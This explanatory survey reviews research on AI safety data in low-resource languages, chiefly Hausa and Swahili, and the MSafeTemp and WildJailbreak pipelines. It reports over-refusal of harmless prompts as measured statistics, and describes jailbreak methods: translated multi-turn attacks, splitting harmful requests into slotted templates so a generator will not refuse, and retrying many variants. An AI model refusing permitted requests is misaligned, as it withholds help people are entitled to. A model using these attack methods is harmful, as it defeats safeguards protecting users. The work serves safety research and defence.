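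## What multilingual safety datasets hold for single languages

Developers training or testing a model in many languages often start from public datasets that cover a dozen or more. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked what such datasets contain for Hausa, Swahili and French, which they chose to represent low, middle and high levels of available data. Their August 2026 audit covers 20 datasets.

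The audit treats each language within each dataset as a separate unit, called a language slice. A dataset may be written by native speakers in one language and machine-translated without review in another, so a description of the whole dataset can mislead a developer who needs only one language. The audit covers 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each slice, the team filled in 31 fields and compared the dataset's paper with the files available online.

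### Six kinds of gap

The table gives an example of each kind of gap and the team's severity ratings.

| Gap | Example | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the text | Experts wrote a benchmark's English seeds, but models and machine translation produced the Hausa text | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Labelling | Annotators of a Kenyan set of extreme speech agreed little more than chance would predict | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
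| Access | The developers of a Hausa set advertised 17,150 tweets but never released them | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Harm categories | No Hausa dataset has a self-harm label | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Reuse | A Swahili set of 101,014 items merges three existing collections | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Measured quality | One pipeline's policy texts scored 66.37 in Hausa and 93.30 in Swahili | Below standard | Above standard | Not measured |

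Only the gaps in origin and access grew steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa. Labelling was worst in Swahili. Only six of the 25 slices had a published measure of annotator agreement in the slice's own language. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, two Hausa slices scored 0.75 and 0.66, while the Swahili slices ranged from 0.13 to 0.55. The lowest score came from a project that had recruited local fact-checkers, so Onuoha and colleagues blame the project's categories rather than its annotators.

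Each slice's severity rating rests on one person's judgment. The list of 20 datasets includes the tweets even though they are unreleased. It also places *TukaBench*, a jailbreak benchmark by Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), under Hausa alone, although the benchmark covers Swahili too. The auditors found only 300 of its 986 Hausa prompts online and concluded that such shortfalls affected only the low-resource language. But two components of the benchmark were missing entirely, so its Swahili prompts may have been incomplete as well.

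### Hausa and Swahili text from one pipeline

The measured difference in quality comes from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a test for guard models in African languages. It is based on English questions that experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules, and two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules. Google Translate then produced the African-language versions.

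A GPT-based scorer rated the translations. The team set the pass mark at 70 after one native speaker in each of four languages, including Hausa and Swahili, checked 20 pairs of policies and conversations. Swahili translations averaged 93.30 for policies and 96.99 for conversations. Hausa conversations also passed, averaging 93.31, but Hausa policies fell below the mark at 66.37.

Onuoha and colleagues concluded that equal treatment had produced unequal quality, and that the substandard Hausa text had stayed in the released dataset. The second conclusion is only partly right, because Abdullahi and colleagues removed every test pair in which either part scored below 70 but never scored the training data, which includes 1,656 Hausa pairs.

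| Language | Country of the seed questions | Average policy score | Test pairs before filtering | Test pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | Ghana | 95.33 | 345 | 345 |
| Akan | Ghana | 94.70 | 313 | 313 |
| Swahili | Kenya | 93.30 | 435 | 435 |
| Zulu | South Africa | 82.85 | 344 | 318 |
| Xhosa | South Africa | 69.68 | 391 | 263 |
| Hausa | Nigeria | 66.37 | 468 | 278 |
| Luganda | Uganda | 62.08 | 166 | 74 |
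| Yoruba | Nigeria | 54.32 | 317 | 144 |
| Nyanja | Malawi | 48.61 | 144 | 39 |
| Igbo | Nigeria | 42.62 | 388 | 98 |

The comparison is less controlled than the audit suggests. The Hausa questions came from Nigeria and the Swahili questions from Kenya, so Google Translate translated different texts. All three Nigerian languages scored below 70, while both Ghanaian languages scored about 95.

The amount of text available in each language does not explain this pattern. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists 630 megabytes of web text for Hausa but only 25 for Twi, a variety of Akan. The Nigerian policies may have been harder to translate, or the scorer may be unreliable in some languages.

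### Self-harm and sexual content

The audit counts a harm category as natively covered only if people wrote or posted the text in that language. By this standard, Hausa has data on hate speech and harassment. Swahili has data on both, as well as on political misinformation and some on incitement to violence. French has data on hate speech, harassment, self-harm and sexual content.

Neither Swahili nor Hausa has any native data on self-harm or sexual content. Swahili has translated prompts on both subjects, which native speakers adapted to the culture. Hausa has translated prompts on sexual content but none on self-harm. Onuoha and colleagues consider the lack of native data on these subjects the most worrying gap, because people often refer to them through idiom and euphemism that translated English would miss. They did not test whether models handle such wording worse.

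Their search was not exhaustive, and new datasets have appeared since. In October 2026, Azime and colleagues released about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Hausa and Swahili. The prompts cover ten categories, which include sexual content but not self-harm. These prompts would not count as native either, because a language model wrote them in English about local situations and native speakers corrected the machine translations.

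A crowdsourced set may come closer. It contains 4,216 tests from 307 contributors, as tech.africa reported in *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026). About a third of the tests are in Swahili and a fifth in Hausa, according to the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* page of GSMA, the mobile industry association that helped organize the project. The page lists the eight most common risk categories, which do not include self-harm or sexual content.

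### Single requests and longer conversations

To connect the gaps in data with the behaviour of models, the auditors rely on *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026), a retest of seven commercial models. The retest used English prompts machine-translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now several generations old.

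Single translated requests from MultiJail rarely worked. Attack success rates were below 10% except for DeepSeek in Kiswahili (13.0%, about six prompts) and isiZulu (17.4%, about eight prompts).

Multi-turn conversations worked much better. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model in English, translated them, and sent the messages in order regardless of the model's replies. They also had native speakers continue such conversations and adapt to its replies. The table gives the percentage of conversations that produced harmful answers.

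| Language | Scripted, lowest and highest model | Scripted, average | Native speakers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7–83.6 | 73 | 88 |
| Afrikaans | 60.0–78.2 | 69 | 89 |
| Kiswahili | 41.8–70.9 | 62 | 63 |
| isiZulu | 21.8–58.2 | 49 | 62 |
| isiXhosa | 21.8–58.2 | 46 | 58 |

The audit gives a range of roughly 42% to 71% for low-resource languages in general, but those figures are for Kiswahili alone, and the retest did not include Hausa. The difference between single requests and conversations is also partly due to selection, since every conversation had already succeeded against some model, while the single requests had not been screened this way.

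Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower attack success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor translation rather than better safeguards. Attack success rose with translation quality (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92), and models gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in those two languages. The gains made by native speakers are weaker evidence for this explanation, because English gained 15 points without translation, more than either isiXhosa or isiZulu. Adapting to the models' replies probably mattered too. The native speakers also tested only three models, whereas the averages for scripted attacks match a calculation over all seven.

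### Whether thin data causes the failures

Onuoha and colleagues argue that model failures match gaps in the available data. Most native Hausa and Swahili data consists of single messages, and models now resist most single translated requests. Multi-turn attacks still work, and the only multi-turn data they found for the two languages in their audit was the synthetic, machine-translated set by Abdullahi and colleagues. They call this a correspondence, "not a demonstrated causal chain". They do not know what data companies train on, and companies may have neglected multi-turn data because nobody had shown them the weakness.

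The English results are a more serious problem for the argument because scripted multi-turn attacks succeeded more often in English than in Swahili, even though English has far more safety data than any of the other languages. These attacks seem to exploit a general weakness that more Swahili data alone would not remove. In addition, much of the native single-message data consists of tweets labelled for hate speech, which would help a classifier recognize abuse but would not directly teach an assistant to refuse a dangerous request.

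Another explanation is that refusals learned in English fail to carry over to other languages. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) suggests that models tie refusal to English word fragments, so a request with the same intent in a West African language may not trigger it. In that benchmark, models refused about 90% of English probes but only 40% of Hausa ones, although each language had just 14 probes.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for this failure inside small open models. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on safe English prompts from its average on harmful ones, and treated the difference, r, as the English refusal signal. They calculated the same difference, s, for each African language, and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

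retained share = 100 × (r · s) / (r · r)

In Hausa, the share ranged from about −4% to 1% across three models. In Swahili, it was about 27% in a Llama model but negative in the other two. English safety training therefore seems to have little effect in these languages, at least in small models. The measurement cannot show whether the models lack safety data or a basic grasp of the language, and the team did not examine the models' answers.

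Azime and colleagues came closest to a direct test of limited data. They trained small open models on 46,306 generated examples in English and African languages, which paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. A judge model then scored the safety of the trained models' responses from 0 to 100.

| Student | African languages, before → after | English, before → after |
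|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.5 → 73.9 | 70.5 → 83.0 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | 50.3 → 68.7 | 78.4 → 84.4 |

The gap between English and the African languages shrank from 20 points to 9 for one student model and from 28 to 16 for the other. The new data clearly helped, though the test prompts came from the same pipeline as the training examples. The team did not train a comparison model on English examples alone, so the African-language text may not account for all of the improvement. The prompts were single messages, so the results don't cover multi-turn conversations.

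### Answers that miss the point

Attacks in these languages can fail because the model understands the request poorly, as happened with encoded requests. To distinguish poor comprehension from refusal, Akinode and colleagues classified answers as refusals, harmful answers or off-target answers. When requests moved from English to six African languages, the average share of harmful answers across 16 models rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%, and off-target answers rose from 6.1% to 20.1%.

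The attack success rate can be misleading. For GPT-3.5, it barely changed, from 39.9% in English to 38.1% in the African languages, while refusals fell from 56.3% to 17.8%. Some models did become more harmful, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, whose attack success rate rose from 13.9% to 32.6%.

Native speakers also labelled answers from five models to the same 50 harmful prompts in each language. The table gives their majority verdicts in percent. The fifth column shows the share of answers that were harmful, excluding off-target answers.

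| Language | Refused | Harmful | Off-target | Harmful, excluding off-target | Agreement with GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 32 | 79.8 |
| Hausa | 42.8 | 47.6 | 9.6 | 53 | 69.5 |
| Chichewa | 36.4 | 41.6 | 22.0 | 53 | 66.1 |
| Yoruba | 26.8 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 56 | 60.6 |
| Igbo | 26.8 | 22.0 | 51.2 | 45 | 57.8 |
| Amharic | 15.2 | 21.6 | 63.2 | 59 | 57.0 |

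The models refused only 15% of the Amharic requests, although Amharic looks like the safest of the six languages by attack success rate alone. Hausa and Swahili had almost the same share of off-target answers, so these comprehension failures can't explain why harmful answers were much more common in Hausa. That difference is consistent with the audit's ranking of the two languages but doesn't identify a cause.

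Local content creates a separate difficulty. When the team rewrote standard harmful prompts to mention African places and institutions, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 9% to 24% in Swahili and from 3% to 23% in English. The rewritten prompts were also more detailed, which may account for part of the rise. Translating a standard English test would still miss this weakness, much of which would show up in an English test with local references.

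### Judges in low-resource languages

Model judges were least reliable in the languages where off-target answers were most common. GPT-4.1, the main judge in the study by Akinode and colleagues, agreed with native speakers on 65.1% of answers overall. Newer judges agreed with them only slightly more often, Gemini 3.5 on 69.5% of answers and Claude Opus 5 on 68.2%.

The judge, GPT-4.1, may also undercount harmful answers. GPT-4o's attack success rate in African languages was 23.5% when GPT-4.1 judged answers to the full set of prompts, and 47.0% when native speakers judged answers to their 50 prompts. The native speakers' figure was higher for all five models they checked. The two sets of prompts differ, so the size of any undercount is uncertain.

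Azime and colleagues report much better agreement. Reviewers accepted at least 87% of the labels that GPT-5.6 Sol gave to answers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. The native speakers in the other study chose labels independently, which is a harder test for a judge than having reviewers accept or reject its labels.

When Azime and colleagues tested possible judges, Claude Fable 5 returned no verdict for 71% of items with unsafe African-language prompts and 63% of those with unsafe English prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no verdict for 36% and 5%, but it labeled every item with a safe prompt. If researchers drop unlabeled items, they lose mainly harmful requests, and with Gemini they would lose about seven times as large a share in African languages as in English.

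## MSafeTemp: 2,500 English prompts turned into 1.8 million in 44 languages

Developers can try to generate safety data in languages where native data is scarce. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, ETH Zurich, October 2026) describes one way to do this. Its dataset, MSafeTemp, expands 2,500 harmful English prompts from WildGuardMix into 1,841,915 prompts in 44 languages. A second part, reserved for testing, expands 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages.

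The team wanted to avoid two problems with translation. Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. A plain translation also keeps the examples in the English prompt, so it leaves out the groups, institutions and slurs that matter to speakers of the other language.

### From prompt to template

The generator is Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, and the judge is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The generator first finds the shortest phrases that make an English prompt harmful, usually one to three words each. It replaces each phrase with a slot, a blank labelled with the type of thing that belongs there. The judge then checks that the template makes sense on its own and stays faithful to the original prompt.

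Next, the generator translates the text around the slots and leaves the slot labels in English. If the judge finds a mistake in the translation, the generator corrects only the faulty passage, up to three times. It then writes two paraphrases of the translated template and fills each of the three versions about five times, so one seed can yield 15 harmful prompts per language. The judge checks every filled prompt.

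The example below uses a template that the team made from a HarmBench request about bullying. The slot labels are shortened here, and the harmless filling in the last row is invented.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the harmful phrases | Write a message encouraging [group] to join in the [activity] of a [person]. |
| Translate the template into German | Schreibe eine Nachricht, in der [group] dazu aufgerufen wird, an der [activity] gegen [person] teilzunehmen. |
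| Fill the slots with harmless terms | Schreibe eine Nachricht, in der die Schüler dazu aufgerufen werden, an der Schneeballschlacht gegen die Lehrer teilzunehmen. |

The finished prompt is a request for a message urging pupils to join a snowball fight against their teachers. The verb "wird" had to become "werden" because the pupils are plural. Pasting words into slots would produce bad grammar in many languages, so the generator writes the whole sentence each time.

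Harmless prompts like this one are meant to limit over-refusal. They were hard to produce, and the judge accepted only 52% of the candidates made from the WildGuardMix seeds. The dataset has 186,639 harmless prompts that an assistant can answer in full. Another 20,528 have a legitimate purpose, but a good answer must leave out some dangerous detail. The team measured over-refusal only on the prompts that can be answered in full.

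The third kind of filling uses local references. For nearly every language, the generator wrote a "cultural card", typically with a few dozen groups, organizations, events and charged terms. A judge selected the entries, if any, that made sense in each template. Only 28% of the WildGuardMix templates had a suitable entry, and they yielded 97,120 local prompts.

### Fewer refusals, but the same 2,500 ideas

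Templates reduce refusals because they split a harmful request into two parts that look harmless separately. Gemma can translate a sentence about a group and an activity because the sentence contains nothing it was trained to avoid. Templates stop helping when Gemma fills the slots, because it then has to write a complete harmful request. It evidently did so, since the pipeline produced 94% of the harmful prompts the team aimed for. The team did not measure how often Gemma refused to translate the original prompts, so it is unclear how much the templates helped.

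Each seed produced an average of 737 prompts, which differ in language, wording and detail. About 71% of the terms that filled the harmful slots were distinct within their language, and low-resource languages were no less varied than others. However, the name Elena turned up in 30 languages, along with names typical of machine-written fiction, such as Elara and Kaelen.

All the prompts derived from a seed still involve much the same kind of request and scenario. Of the 500 seeds set aside for testing, 112 mainly concern erotic content and one concerns chemical or biological misuse. The 1.8 million prompts therefore cover 44 languages but have the same gaps in subject matter as the original 2,500.

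The team put all prompts generated from 2,000 of the seeds in the training set and all prompts generated from the other 500 in the test set, so no test request appears in the training set in another language or wording. But the same generator produced both sets by the same method, and a student model could learn the generator's style.

### Leading models in English and in translation

The team used both parts of the dataset to test eight openly available models, including Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, which ETH Zurich helped develop. A safety version of GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers. The table gives attack success and over-refusal rates in percent. "English" means the unaltered English prompt, and the WildGuardMix columns cover only the 500 test seeds.

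| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, local | HarmBench, over-refusal | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
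| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 29.6 |

Olmo would have looked nearly perfect in an English-only test. It refused all 200 original HarmBench requests but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated prompts. The templates alone don't explain the higher rate, because Olmo gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of the English prompts made from them. Across the translations, the rate ranged from 2.4% in French to 25.8% in Albanian. It was 7.8% in Amharic, compared with 24.4% in Greek, although Amharic has far less text available. Olmo may understand Amharic too poorly to give many harmful answers, as other models did in the study by Akinode and colleagues.

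On average, Llama was most vulnerable in English, but its attack success rate varied widely between languages. The rate was 8.0% on English prompts made from the templates and higher in 15 of the other 59 languages, reaching 16.0% in Yoruba.

Qwen's average attack success rate stayed below 1% throughout, and its highest rate in any language on the translated HarmBench prompts was 1.2%, in Zulu. GPT-OSS-20B's rates were similarly low, but it refused between a third and nearly half of the harmless prompts. Qwen was much more helpful on HarmBench, though it refused 17% of the harmless prompts based on WildGuardMix.

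Even when a model's average rate of harmful answers is low, a persistent attacker can still get one by trying many variants of a request. Each of the 200 HarmBench requests had roughly 870 translated variants. At least one variant got a harmful answer from Qwen for 85 of the requests, and from Olmo for all 200.

Small changes in the details often determined whether the model gave a harmful answer. Filling each translated HarmBench template only once would have shown that 12.3% of them could produce a harmful answer from Apertus-70B, compared with 29.9% when all the fillings were used. Generating many variants of one idea can therefore be useful for testing, even though it adds no new ideas.

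### Prompts with local references

Local references usually made attacks less successful. In a comparison of seven models across languages, they significantly lowered the attack success rate for five models on HarmBench and six on the WildGuardMix test. They raised it only for Apertus-8B on HarmBench. The comparison isn't quite even, because the translated averages match those for the full set of templates, while only about a quarter of the templates accepted a local reference. Some of the difference may therefore come from the requests in that quarter rather than from the local references.

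Hausa was an exception, with local HarmBench prompts succeeding more often than translated ones against seven of the eight models. The success rate rose from 11.0% to 19.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 10.1% to 22.2% for Apertus-8B, and from 11.1% to 38.6% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. These figures appear to rest on about 176 prompts, which no native Hausa speaker rated. Still, they fit what Akinode and colleagues found when they added African references.

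Neuwinger and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same requests in 12 languages and changing only the terms in the slots. Apertus-8B gave harmful answers to 11.2% of the prompts with generic terms and 13.1% of those with local ones. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the rates were 14.0% and 13.3%.

Models failed at similar rates on both versions, but often on different requests. Of the requests that made a model fail in either version, only 40% to 45% did so in both. About a quarter of all the failures appeared only with local terms. In one German example, a small Olmo model refused five generic versions of a request to organize harassment, including one aimed at a football referee. It complied when the prompt named a real extremist movement and the people it targets.

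The team concluded that local prompts expose failures that translation alone misses. But two sets of generic terms would probably also produce different failures, because the results depend so much on the details in the slots. Without comparing two such sets, it isn't clear how many of the new failures came from the local references and how many from using different words. Localizing a prompt can also change the harm it describes. In a Swiss German example, a prompt about refusing to hire older people became one about refusing to hire asylum seekers.

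In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA adapted content to a culture before translating it. A language model picks out the culturally specific examples in an English safety dataset. A second model rewrites these in English for the target culture, and Google Translate translates the result. The team chose a rewriting model and a translator that did not refuse harmful text. The dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages, and the team used it to train a guard model with 8 billion parameters.

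Adapting the text in English makes expressions that exist only in the target language unlikely to appear. MSafeTemp can include them because it adds its local terms after translation. Joshi and colleagues also found that the rewriting model sometimes returned a text unchanged or made only superficial changes.

Cultural adaptation helped the guard only a little, raising its average F1 over eight tests from 81.69% with translation alone to 82.78%. Most of that gain came from two tests, PolyGuardPrompts and XSafety. The score fell slightly, from 90.39% to 89.87%, on RTP-LX, a test that people translated and annotated to capture culturally specific toxic language. Adding jailbreak examples and filtering more strictly raised the overall average to 84.17%.

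The filtering may have removed some of the most useful examples. After each adaptation, four models voted on whether the new text was harmful, and the pipeline kept the text only if their vote matched the original label. This discards any example that is harmful in one culture and harmless in another.

### Assistants trained on MSafeTemp

To test whether the data could improve an assistant, Neuwinger and colleagues first fine-tuned several models that had already had safety training. Gemma generated refusals for the harmful prompts and helpful answers for the harmless ones, and GPT-OSS-120B checked them. The training mixture for Apertus contained about 208,000 harmful prompts, 201,000 harmless ones and 1.85 million ordinary instructions. They trained Llama and Olmo on 400,000 examples sampled from the same mixture.

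The second stage was preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The fine-tuned student wrote several answers to each prompt, and a judge picked out good and bad ones. For each pair, the student tried to minimize the loss

L = −log σ(β[d(good) − d(bad)]) + 0.2N

where d is the logarithm of how much more likely the student has become to give that answer since this stage began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the student shifts probability from the bad answer to the good one. The last term, N, grows if the good answer itself becomes unlikely.

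For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs came from harmless prompts. The fine-tuned student almost never gave harmful answers, so few harmful prompts produced a pair. This stage therefore mostly taught the student to stop refusing harmless requests.

The table shows each student's results before training, after fine-tuning and after preference training. The figures are percentages, and the first four rows are averages across languages.

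| Measure | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 |
| Attack success, WildGuardMix test | 10.5 → 2.3 → 0.5 | 10.5 → 0.7 → 0.8 | 15.1 → 1.5 → 0.8 |
| Over-refusal, HarmBench | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 |
| Over-refusal, WildGuardMix test | 12.5 → 14.2 → 8.0 | 7.4 → 6.8 → 2.6 | 3.1 → 20.2 → 13.7 |
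| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |

Attack success fell sharply for every student. Apertus also refused fewer harmless prompts than before, while Olmo refused more. Olmo's over-refusal rate on English HarmBench prompts hardly changed, but its average across languages rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, so it became safer in other languages partly by refusing more prompts of all kinds, harmless ones included.

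Llama refused about as many of MSafeTemp's harmless prompts at the end as at the start, but on OR-Bench, an English test from other researchers, its refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The team's judge classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so some of those refusals may be correct. Llama may also have learned to recognize harmless prompts in the generator's style better than harmless prompts in general.

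All three students lost mathematical ability, and preference training restored little of it. The team suspected that the ordinary instructions in the mixture caused the loss, and other results support this. When they trained base models on the safety data alone, the mathematics score fell by about five points for Apertus, barely changed for Llama and rose by about five points for Olmo.

The students improved less on tests from outside the pipeline, where they had less room to improve. On Aya Red-teaming, a multilingual set of human-annotated harmful prompts, harmful answers fell from 0.7% to 0.1% for Apertus and from 0.8% to 0.5% for Llama. On MultiJail, where students trained on o1-mini's answers had become less safe, Llama's average rate of harmful answers outside English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. On a test of toxic text in many languages, Apertus and Llama did slightly worse than before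 training.

These experiments show that the whole mixture works, but not that 1.8 million prompts are necessary. The team didn't train a student on the 2,000 original seeds alone, on plain translations of them, or on only the English prompts. A much smaller set might have done as well, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The prompts are also all single messages, so neither the training nor the tests cover the longer conversations that Marx and Dunaiski used successfully.

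### Languages absent from training

Sixteen of the 60 HarmBench languages do not appear in MSafeTemp's training prompts, so they can be used to test whether refusals carry over. The table compares average attack success rates on translated prompts, in percent, before training and after both stages.

| Student | 43 languages in training | 16 languages not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
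| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |

The models improved almost as much in languages outside the training set as in those it included. Many of the new languages have close relatives in the training set. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, for example, and Galician to Portuguese. But Apertus also improved from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque, which has no known relatives.

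Apertus was weakest in Hausa and Zulu. Its rate fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. Its average over the other 14 languages was 1.4%, close to the rate for languages in training.

Including a language in the training data did not guarantee safety either. Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the training set. Training may have made Olmo better at answering in Amharic without making it better at recognizing harm, much as Qwen became more fluent in Swahili without becoming safer.

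*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes a guard model that relied on transfer between languages from the start. It was trained on 13 languages and intended for 100, whereas HaloGuard 1.0 covers 46. Bansal and Mishra started with XLM-R, which was pretrained on text in 100 languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100, averaged XLM-R's embeddings for each language, and used the averages to sort the languages into eight clusters. They then chose one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster and trained the guard on machine translations of an English safety dataset.

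The larger of the two guards, with about half a billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 86.3% across six tests in English and 84.8% in 11 low-resource languages it was not trained on. It scored lower on JBB-Behaviors, with 71.5% in Hausa and 68.6% in Thai, little better than the 66.7% it would get by flagging every prompt.

Other experiments suggest that training in the target language adds little. A guard trained only on Assamese scored 84.65% on Assamese tests, while one trained only on Hindi scored 83.91%. On Sindhi tests, training on Hindi scored slightly higher than training on Sindhi (86.11% against 85.59%).

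However, all those tests, like the training data, were machine translations of English prompts. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of culturally specific examples that researchers collected directly, the larger guard's F1 was only 56.79%, compared with 76.60% for DuoGuard, a guard of similar size. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result shows the limits of translated data. A guard can transfer well between translations of English prompts and still miss harms that those prompts don't include.

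Joshi and colleagues tested how many training languages a guard needs. On prompts from their own test set, average F1 rose from 79.1% with two training languages to 84.3% with four, but only to 85.3% with twelve. These averages cover 17 languages, including the training languages, and none of the 17 is as poorly resourced as Hausa or Zulu.

### Doubts about the labels

MSafeTemp's measurements depend heavily on a single judge model, so Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-examine 5,000 answers. The new judges agreed only moderately with the original on whether an answer was harmful, scoring 0.40 and 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The original judge was stricter and counted partly compliant answers as harmful. All three judges' ratings showed that the two stages of training together had made the student models safer, but the ratings were less consistent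 on the effect of translation. Apertus-8B's attack success rate on HarmBench was 4.1 points higher in translation than in English according to the original judge, and 1.6 points lower according to Llama Guard 4, though the latter estimate was too noisy to be conclusive.

Human raters had more serious doubts about the harmless prompts. The team collected 15 sets of ratings from people with experience in AI safety or content moderation, each fluent in the language they rated. The raters found the wording natural, with an average score of 4.43 out of 5, and endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They considered 19% of the harmless labels wrong and were unsure about the rest or skipped them. Some said that a softened or fictional request could still be harmful.

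Some of the refusals counted as over-refusal may therefore be reasonable. The doubtful labels also affect training, because the students learned to answer prompts that some people would want them to refuse. The raters saw only the prompts, so they could not judge whether those answers were safe.

The ratings cover Chinese and ten European languages. Raters agreed with 99% of the labels in English and German but only 71% in the other nine languages. No one rated prompts in the African or South Asian languages, and the authors reviewed the cultural cards by hand only for the few languages they knew. People have therefore checked the labels and local references least in many of the languages with the least safety data.

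## Generating variants of jailbreaks already seen: WildJailbreak and Rapid Response

Developers can collect jailbreaks that people have already used and generate variations on them, much as MSafeTemp multiplies harmful requests across languages. WildTeaming does this before a model's release, with thousands of tactics taken from real conversations. Rapid Response does it after release, with as little as one example of each attack. Both methods greatly reduced successful attacks in 2024 tests, but resisting a variation on a known attack is easier than resisting a new kind of attack.

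### Mining tactics from real conversations

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Seoul National University, takes its attacks from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The users in these conversations had not been asked to attack the chatbot. The team selected single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, sent each message to a small model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer.

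The researchers read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then split every prompt into a plain request and the tactics that disguised it, and defined any tactic missing from the list, such as passing harmful content off as humour. It found 105,438 instances of tactics. The researchers grouped tactics with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters.

Real users combined an average of 6.3 tactics per prompt, compared with about two in the publicly available safety datasets the team examined. The mined prompts contained many more clusters than those from any other source, but the other samples had at most 1,400 prompts each, so sample size explains part of that difference.

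WildTeaming generates a new jailbreak by picking several tactics and having a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. One filter rejects rewrites that are off-topic, and another rejects those that are no longer risky enough. In a test on a small Vicuna model, the two filters cut the average number of attempts per success from 3.64 to 2.46. The share of requests that eventually succeeded stayed at 95.1%, so the filters mostly removed rewrites that would have failed anyway.

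The prompt selection kept only single messages, which excluded attacks that build up over a conversation. It also kept only prompts that a 7-billion-parameter model answered harmfully, which probably excluded most encoded inputs because small models often can't read them.

### The four parts of WildJailbreak

The team used this system to build WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. Half the design concerns harmless prompts.

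| Part | Examples | Source of the prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4, across 13 categories of risk | Detailed refusals from GPT-3.5 |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4, imitating the wording or subjects of harmful prompts | Helpful answers from GPT-3.5 |
| Disguised harmful | 82,728 | Plain harmful prompts rewritten with two to seven tactics, then filtered | The refusal to the plain version |
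| Disguised harmless | 78,706 | Plain harmless prompts rewritten with the same system | Helpful answers from GPT-3.5 |

Only the jailbreak tactics come from real users. GPT-4 wrote the underlying harmful requests, so the range of subjects depends on what it produced for each category.

### Training with parts left out

The team trained a Llama 2 base model with 7 billion parameters on 300,000 general instructions, with all refusals removed. For the full version, they also included 50,000 examples from each part of WildJailbreak, and for other versions they left out some parts. The table gives attack success and over-refusal rates in percent. The "web jailbreaks" are templates people had shared online, and the disguised test prompts came from WildTeaming itself.

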